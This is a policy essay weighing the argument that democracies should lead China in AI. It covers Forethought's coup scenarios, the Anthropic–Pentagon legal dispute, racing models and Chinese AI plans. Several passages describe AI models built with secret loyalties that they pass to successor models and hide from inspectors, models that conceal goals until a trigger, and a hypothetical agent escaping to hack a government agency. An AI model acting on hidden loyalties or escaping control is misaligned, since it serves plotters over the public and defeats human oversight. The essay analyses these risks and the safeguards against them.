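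An autocracy that represses its own people but threatens nobody else would be the clearest test of the regime explanation. The United States has allowed sales of advanced chips to Gulf monarchies, so it has not treated autocracy alone as enough reason to block them.

### Coups in a leading democracy

A democracy could also gain the lead in AI and then stop being a democracy. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, as well as machines that can replace soldiers. It argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the people most likely to attempt such a coup.

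Coups are rare in established democracies, and they normally require many people to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove that obstacle:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** Officials could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeys one person. In one scenario, a country facing a military rival hurries to deploy robots that must follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has specified which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.
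- **Secret loyalty.** A company's chief executive could tell its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, some of which might eventually control weapons.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack the army's robots.

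These routes can reinforce one another. A president with exclusive access to an AI that excels at strategy could ask it how to get machines loyal to the president into the army, and an executive could use superior AI to hide AI systems' secret loyalties from inspectors. The plotters might not need to control the whole military, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

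The study estimates that a company could run millions or billions of copies of an AI if, by 2030, AI uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain. It also cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate and could eventually cost less than $1. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until a certain signal appears, which makes secret loyalties more plausible. But nobody has shown that such a model could stage a coup, and the study's scenarios do not establish how likely a coup is.

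According to Forethought, if one country's AI gave it extreme dominance over all others, people who seized power there could effectively control the rest of the world. This is a danger in the democratic lead argument, because a bigger lead would make it worse if the leading country stopped being a democracy. The risk of a coup also rises when a single project is far ahead, so a government that merged its AI companies into one national program to beat China could make a coup easier.

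Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, check models for secret loyalties and give several independent groups access to the strongest AI. They say security measures should restrain even a company's senior executives. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, ensure that no single person commands enough of it to take over, and avoid centralizing AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

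A determined leader could cancel many of these protections. According to the study, however, a leader acting alone could not remove some of them, such as contract terms that the software itself enforces, and removing others would hurt the leader politically. Protections might also prevent the opportunity for a coup from arising, so that a leader never seriously considers one.

### Amodei's limits for democracies

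In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as illegitimate, and says democracies should use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later quoted the essay's call for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

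Amodei would let democracies do much more with AI abroad than at home. He wants them to match and surpass autocracies militarily and to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. He does not rule out fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement, because they can help defend a democracy. Anthropic's terms for the US military reflected a similar distinction. According to the court, by January 2026 they allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and lethal autonomous warfare.

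There is a good reason to treat domestic surveillance differently from spying on a foreign army. A government that reads its opponents' messages can win elections unfairly, silence reporters and intimidate judges, and so destroy the checks that would otherwise stop it. The distinction does little for foreigners, though, since the ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans and excluded even the citizens of allied democracies.

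The distinction between authoritarian and democratic uses is hard to build into the technology. A model that can summarize a million intercepted messages in Chinese can do the same in English, and propaganda written for a foreign audience can spread back home online. Anthropic told the Pentagon that a model could collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A drone that can pick out enemy soldiers without human help could also pick out protesters, which is one reason Forethought worries about whom military AI obeys.

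Even in the United States, the government could carry out what Amodei considers mass surveillance while obeying the law. TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request* describes his concern that the government could buy detailed records about Americans and have AI assemble them into profiles on an unprecedented scale. Location records might once have gone unread because no agency had the staff to study everyone.

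A company that limits how a government may use its AI may be unable to check whether the government complies. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's questions to Claude, and its restrictions were purely contractual. Such limits could be enforced only if courts, legislators or independent inspectors knew what the government was doing and could stop it.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was an unlikely opponent for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Amodei said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that Anthropic had been the most proactive AI company in working with the military, and that the country needed to be defended from autocratic adversaries such as China. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it had signed an agreement with the company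 worth up to $200 million.

That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human oversight.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for products that could endanger government systems, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

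The second threat would have given the government the kind of control over a company that supporters of the democratic lead argument associate with China. Reason (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called part of the act "a more straightforwardly Soviet power" because it lets the government command the production of goods. The two threats were also hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to it.

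Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The Pentagon had a serious argument. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a commander needs to know that software will work during an operation. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects the executive's questioning to the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president,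 Nicolás Maduro, and notes that Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding.

None of this explains why the Pentagon needed to do more than find another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help it do. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that one of the two laws did not apply, because it concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos.

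Anthropic lost its other case a month later, on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that the law does not require bad intent, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important military operations.

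The courts emphasized different facts about Anthropic's control over Claude. Lin found that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the department could test each new version before use. Katsas replied that the military would need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. These findings are compatible, because Anthropic could train its next model to refuse more requests even though it cannot change one already installed. It matters a great deal whether the department's tests would reveal such a change, and the government did not explain in its record why they would miss it.

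The courts disagreed about retaliation. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on regulation. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law covered deception and sabotage, not a company that openly enforced its own restrictions. Bot Mutiny quotes her warning about the choice facing Anthropic's likely replacement: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

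The rulings partly protect Anthropic. Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But the appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

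### A difference of degree

The dispute shows how a democratic government reacted when a company tried to rule out mass surveillance of Americans, though it doesn't show that the Pentagon planned any. Anthropic could refuse in public, sue, and win one of its two cases. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, former military leaders, and employees of OpenAI and Google. A Chinese AI company that defied the army would have no comparable protection.

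But one company's refusal may not change what the government can do. According to Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn’t the Hero We Need*, Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted "all lawful uses". Protection against domestic surveillance then depends mainly on what the law forbids, and Congress could strengthen that protection by restricting the purchase and analysis of Americans' data. Nonzero would have preferred that the companies also insist on compliance with international law, which would give some protection to people outside the United States. It doubts that Amodei's contract terms would restrain American belligerence.

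The second premise is therefore defensible as a claim about degree. People in a working democracy have a better chance of discovering and ending the misuse of AI than people in China, which is a reason to prefer that democracies lead. The strength of that reason depends on whether the courts remain independent, officials obey them, and anyone outside the executive can see how it uses AI. Following Forethought's advice to write limits into government contracts and buy from several suppliers would help preserve democracies' advantage. The Pentagon made both harder when it punished a supplier for the limits in its contract.

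## What a technological lead is supposed to achieve

Even if powerful AI is safer in a working democracy than in a dictatorship, the dictatorship still has its own AI. The third premise of the democratic lead argument is that a lead prevents or limits the dictatorship's misuse of that AI. Supporters usually expect the lead to deter attacks, let democracies set the rules for AI, and give them leverage in negotiations and time for safety work. These benefits require different kinds of lead. A company with the best model may have time for more safety tests even if no army uses the model, but the model will not deter attacks until soldiers or hackers can use it.

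### Ahead in what?

A country can lead in the capability of its best models, in compute, in the use of AI at home, in sales abroad or in military use. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China, including one to bring AI into national security agencies and another to bring it into the economy.

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that a lead in one part of the AI industry does not automatically carry over to the others. American companies had the best models when he wrote in January, but the best Chinese models were already almost as good for drafting text, writing routine code or answering customers. Chinese companies could gain ground by selling cheaper models around the world and by putting AI into machines and factories. Kahl therefore thinks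 the United States and China will most likely lead in different parts of the industry, with neither winning overall.

The best reply is that better models could produce the other advantages. Anthropic argues that frontier models will speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead in many technologies. This has become more plausible since Kahl wrote. In September 2026, Amodei reported that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. But a country still needs factories to turn research into drones or medicines, and China is the world's largest manufacturer.

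The size of the lead also depends on whether people measure it in models or in compute. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States leads China by a few months in AI research but has about nine times as much compute. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies, for example to defend computer networks. Extra compute speeds up research less than proportionally, because researchers cannot do everything in parallel. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese competitor might do research about 1.9 times as fast.

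### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the one it hopes for, the US government has cracked down on chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers, and distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. The lead attracts allies, who buy American AI and help set international norms, and their support strengthens the lead.

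In the other scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open and sold China more chips. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has put them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers have broken into more foreign infrastructure, while Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the world. The United States loses ground despite having slightly better models because China makes better use of its own, which is close to what Kahl predicts.

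Anthropic supports some steps in this account much better than others:

| Step | What Anthropic offers in support |
|---|---|
| Stricter controls produce a lead of 12 to 24 months | Estimates of Chinese chip production, and Chinese executives' complaints about shortages |
| More compute leads to better models, which help build the next ones | The past relationship between compute and capability |
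| Better models win customers and allies | Some reasoning, though cheap Chinese models succeed in the second scenario |
| The lead deters aggression | An assertion, with an example from cyber defense |
| Democracies use the extra time to set rules | An assumption |
| China becomes more willing to cooperate | An assumption |
| Developers feel less pressure to skip safety work | Reasoning about competition |

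The cyber defense example is strong. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, state hackers might have found those flaws before anyone fixed them. Even a lead of a few months can therefore protect people. But it is not clear why protection against hacking would discourage China from, say, blockading Taiwan.

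Anthropic's claim that the lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules is weaker. A government that won its lead by moving quickly may not want to stop and write them, and China might ignore them at home. Even in the hopeful scenario, Chinese companies still serve a small group of autocracies, and Chinese police could do much of their work with models that are one or two years old. Anthropic does not explain how a lead would prevent that.

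Anthropic also expects a large lead to make China more cooperative. A lead might do so, since a country that cannot win has less to lose by accepting limits. But China may also suspect that the limits are meant to keep it behind. The history of nuclear weapons is discouraging. From 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control, blockaded West Berlin and built a bomb of its own. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal.

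On safety, Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test using a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese labs at the frontier, but they do not show that American labs would become more careful with a larger lead.

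Neither scenario has the United States gaining a wide lead and then abusing it or losing control of its AI, so the comparison makes a lead look safer than it may be.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Some supporters of a lead expect much more from it than Anthropic does. They hope for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to allow complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes people with this view as believing that the leader could eventually maintain or widen its lead indefinitely. Aschenbrenner argued that if AI began improving itself very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough for such an advantage, because it could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond human ability.

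Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that small leads would have this effect. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Progress may be more gradual than supporters of a race seem to imagine, with no level of AI that would let a country dominate everyone at the level below. If we number the levels, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but gain very little over one at level 29. A country might also need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to build even with better software.

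Bauschard wants anyone who claims that a lead is dangerous to say what one side could do to the other. He asks whether the system works outside a benchmark (a standard test of AI), whether the military could deploy it at scale, whether it would defeat the other side's countermeasures, and whether the advantage would survive the next model release. His example of a serious lead is a Chinese system that can attack American weapons and infrastructure when American systems cannot detect the attack or recover from it.

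Mythos Preview shows that a model can nearly meet this standard without new factories, because a software flaw can be exploited as soon as someone finds it. Bauschard's objection is much stronger against Amodei's fear that China could dominate democracies with AI-driven drones. China would have to build the drones, supply them and get them past defenses that the democracies would also be improving.

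Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to domination. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could locate submarines and so defeat nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even superintelligence would have trouble overcoming those countermeasures. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) adds that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that AI could attack. Nobody can rule out that a superintelligence would overcome deterrence, but a government that counted on this would be risking the destruction of its cities by relying on technology that does not exist.

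The leader would also have to be willing to use its advantage. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could permanently win a military AI race only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. The United States did none of these things to the Soviet Union when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Anthropic avoids this difficulty by rejecting a finish line and describing an "ongoing contest for advantage". Its argument requires a lead only large enough to improve defense and bargaining, but that lead must last.

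### Theft, distillation and open weights

Leads in AI models have been short. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but according to Arbel and Tokson, the release itself showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI, but that this difference did not produce a lasting gap in capability.

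Distillation helps rivals catch up faster. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Distillation creates a conflict between leading in capability and leading in adoption, because a company that sells its best model around the world also gives more people a chance to copy it. Keeping the model private would prevent distillation but would give up customers Anthropic wants democracies to win.

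A private model can still be stolen, and a rival with its weights could immediately catch up on years of work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which protects against the most determined attacks by well-equipped states. They put AI companies at about level two or three and think reaching four or five would take more than a few months.

Labs don't need to steal a model whose weights are openly released, and both American and Chinese labs have benefited from this openness. DeepSeek built some versions of R1 on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, and Meta reportedly assigned engineers to study DeepSeek's techniques. Open weights also limit how much a lead can protect against misuse by criminals or terrorists. If a Chinese lab publishes the weights of a dangerous model a year after an American lab builds a similar one, the lead has given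 defenders a year to prepare.

Chipmaking is much harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because both depend on factories, huge investments and skills that are hard to write down. A spy who steals a model's weights does not get the chips needed to run millions of copies. This is the best reason to expect a lasting American advantage, and a reason to measure the lead in compute.

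AI that improves itself could quickly make a stolen model obsolete. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would keep accelerating, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last and developers would still need hardware and electricity. If they are right, a rival could catch up once its own AI started improving itself.

### Why close races are dangerous

Anthropic's claim that a wide lead is good for safety has some theoretical support. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

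A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake the leader, the follower must set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. It can then expect a payoff of slightly less than s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if:

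s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e

With a lead of Δ and enmity of e, the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety. With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the safety level to 0.4.

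To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 2 and enmity is 1, their formula gives two teams a 42 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity reduces the chance to 23 percent. If enmity stays at 1 but there are five teams, the chance rises to 67 percent. These numbers illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of the real danger.

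Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 2 and maximum enmity, the risk is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both capabilities are known to both teams. The risk rises because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety, while a team with no information can only plan for an average rival. When enmity is low and capability matters little, however, sharing all capability information can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

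In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyze a race between two companies that can keep adjusting their speed in response to each other. If a company can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so secrecy gives both companies less reason to hold back. Armstrong's teams, by contrast, choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. Knowing that a rival is close may tempt a company to take fewer precautions, but two companies that want to slow down together need to see whether the other is doing so.

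Armstrong's model is an argument for both widening the lead and reducing hostility, and Anthropic's paper relies mostly on the first. In the model, the leader's safety level also depends on the follower's hostility, because the follower decides whether to overtake. This implies that the United States could be more cautious if China were less afraid of an American victory. A policy that doubled both the lead and China's fear of it would leave the leader's safety level unchanged.

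In the model, the lead is also the gap between the two best teams, whatever country they are in. In Anthropic's hopeful scenario, several labs share the frontier, all of them American. These labs could be two years ahead of China and still rush their models out to beat one another. A national lead would make them safer only if they also agreed to slow down or the government made them.

### A race nobody can win

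In Armstrong's model, a team can choose complete safety if it goes more slowly. Tegmark argues that nobody building AGI has this choice yet, because nobody knows how to control AGI. In *The Hopium Wars*, his October 2024 response to the entente strategy, he distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He expects that if the United States tries to scale up quickly, China will respond by doing the same, and both sides will cut corners.

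Tegmark proposes developing "tool AI" instead, which he defines as AI that people can control and use for specific goals. Governments would set safety standards for it as they do for drugs and aircraft. They would forbid AGI until its developers could calculate the risk and show it was low enough. Tegmark thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, then coordinate them and press other countries to follow.

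Tegmark's argument is strongest if no developer will be able to control AGI when it arrives. If careful developers have a better chance of controlling it than reckless ones, it matters who is ahead. A developer with a wide lead could wait for better methods of control, which it could not do with a rival close behind. Stopping would also not be enough to make the United States safe, because another country could still build AGI.

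This reply defends having a lead, but not using all of it to go faster. Amodei has since moved closer to Tegmark's position on speed. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). He still wants democracies to stay ahead during that time.

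### How China might respond

Whether a race is worthwhile depends partly on how much the loser would lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A country that wins by racing has an 85 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If its rival has paused, racing is worth at most 0.85, while pausing too is worth at least 1 − W. Racing can therefore be the better choice only if W is greater than 0.15. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world will think W is close to 1, so talk of decisive advantage can itself make racing look sensible.

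Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument with a simple game. They start with payoffs that make racing the best choice whatever the other country does. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because winning may not bring domination.

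With these new numbers, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint. But a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better by racing if its rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on the further claim that a country can influence its rival, and that China is less likely to race if the United States does not.

A country that feared permanent defeat might attack or sabotage its rival as well as race it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make them quick to attack in a crisis. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were nearing AGI. The more decisive and lasting the expected lead,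 the more reason China would have to act before the United States achieved it.

There are good replies to this worry. An attack could start a nuclear war, which would be far worse for China than coming second in AI. China has also faced broad American chip controls since 2022 without going to war. And giving up the lead might not reassure Beijing, which in 2017 set a goal of leading the world in AI and might see American restraint as an opportunity.

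Still, China may see little difference between a lead meant for defense and one meant for domination. When Amodei proposed an AI slowdown in September 2026, he also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported China's hostile response. Beijing has an interest in getting the chips, so its public complaints are weak evidence of what its leaders fear. But in Anthropic's hopeful scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and China has no assurance that the lead will ever stop growing.

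## Whether China is racing and how far behind it is

The fourth premise of the democratic lead argument is that China is close behind and would continue if the West slowed down. Whether this is true depends on what China's leaders want and what Chinese companies can build. Outsiders have to infer the leaders' aims from plans, speeches and budgets. The companies' abilities are easier to check, because researchers can test released models and study satellite images of data centers.

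### What Chinese officials have written

China's main blueprint for AI is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy and everyday life. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists its six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. They include agriculture, medical diagnosis, smart homes and law enforcement. As Transformer points out, the blueprint never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems.

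The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI only to say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the commitment may be weaker than it sounds in English. The plan's language on chips is much more forceful. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to Congress in April, quoted its call for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls.

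In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article calling for the "sound and orderly development" of AI. Chen warned that hostile forces could use AI to mass-produce political rumors, that foreign spies could use it to collect secrets, and that the law was not keeping up with it. But he also called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and urged China to mobilize resources nationwide, according to Cowhig's translation. Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown even as it issued these warnings, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026).

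Both sides can therefore quote Chen, who wants AI that the Party can control, but not necessarily less of it. The plans are better evidence, since thousands of officials take their priorities from them. Still, a government with a secret AGI project would be unlikely to announce it in a five-year plan, though it would have more trouble hiding the spending and hardware.

### Money, labs and the army

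The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but they have far less money for it than their American competitors. Transformer reports that Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years. According to Chan, Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Many Chinese companies cannot get the chips or the capital to spend as much, so their lower spending does not show that their executives want AGI any less.

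The Chinese state is spending heavily too, but much of the money goes to goals other than AGI. A key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund is "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Chan compares the government's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project. That effort is the closest thing China has to a crash program in AI. Its purpose is to end dependence on foreign chips, though the Chinese-made chips could later be used to train an AGI.

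A state-led AGI project would need to concentrate a great deal of compute, and Transformer found no concerted move to do that. Satellite images support this. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a broad search of Chinese data centers by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch examined the leading candidates closely and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which is small by American standards. China could still link many smaller sites or rent computers abroad, but running a secret national project on foreign machines that Washington might cut off would be a large risk.

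Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defense and attack. Describing AI's risks, Chen said that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield, according to the summary in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). He cited the use of AI in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran. The Chinese army does not publish its AI spending, so outsiders cannot compare that spending with the army's ambitions.

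China's military purchases of AI are evidence for the claim that authoritarian states will use AI to coerce others, and Taiwan has good reason to worry about them. They are much weaker evidence that China is racing to build AGI, because an army can buy software that identifies ships or steers drones without expecting anyone to build a machine that outperforms humans at everything.

### A different race, or the same one

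Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. He sees the AI+ Initiative as consistent with how Chinese leaders viewed AI six years earlier. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries gain from such technologies by using them widely, and one country generating electricity does not stop another from doing the same.

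Chan argues that China is running several races at once:

- **Efficiency.** Chinese labs try to get more out of scarce chips. For example, many of their models activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, which reduces the computing needed to run them.
- **Adoption.** Chinese companies give away strong open-weight models, and these have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.
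- **Physical machines.** Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

The House committee that heard Chan's testimony takes a darker view. Its full name includes the phrase "Strategic Competition Between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party", and it titled the hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Anthropic also treats China as a rival in frontier AI. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first.

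Distillation is the best evidence for this view, since companies that put so much effort into copying American models clearly want to catch up. To show a national campaign, however, the committee would need evidence that the state ordered the copying or directed the labs toward AGI. Chan considers distillation serious but says it cannot fully explain the labs' progress, because their published research contains real innovations.

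The two readings also overlap. In Anthropic's unfavorable scenario for 2028, China gains ground mainly through faster adoption, which is one of the races Chan describes. Chan also told the committee that the United States must keep its lead in frontier models and continue to restrict advanced chips. He differs more in emphasis, since he thinks most of the effort should go into strengthening American AI.

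Chan's own testimony shows a weakness in the different-races thesis. He attributes China's priorities partly to Beijing's policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. A lab without the chips or money to train a giant model has good reason to say that efficiency matters more. If the shortage is the main reason for China's current priorities, they are weak evidence of what it would do with ten times as many chips.

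### Whether China would start

China has responded to American policy with a crash program before. According to Chan, China had wanted a strong chip industry for decades, but the first Trump administration's restrictions and the broad controls of 2022 and 2023 made self-sufficiency a priority for the whole Party-state. An American breakthrough in AI could have a similar effect. At least one powerful minister, Chen, is watching the frontier closely, as his article cited Claude Mythos and an OpenAI hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that cyber conflict had entered a new phase.

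American talk of a race could also help persuade Beijing to join one. Transformer calls this a possible "self-fulfilling prophecy" and describes an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the Trump administration released a plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI". A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's account, but such talk could plausibly weaken the case of officials who wanted caution.

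The Party also has reasons to hold back. Hengesbaugh argues in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* that a one-party state will not tolerate technology it can't control. He guesses that Chinese developers would not fare well if their AI agent escaped and hacked a government agency. This is a good reason to expect strict supervision of companies, but a weaker reason to expect restraint from the state, which might decide that the most powerful AI is safest in its own hands.

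If China did start to race, it could pool the compute that its companies now use separately. Parrack considers this possibility in arguing that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. He estimates that America has nine times as much AI compute as China, so all of China's compute together would equal about 11 percent of America's. An American company with more than that share would still have more compute than the entire Chinese project. Pooling would make China a more serious competitor, but catching up would require many more chips, which take years to produce.

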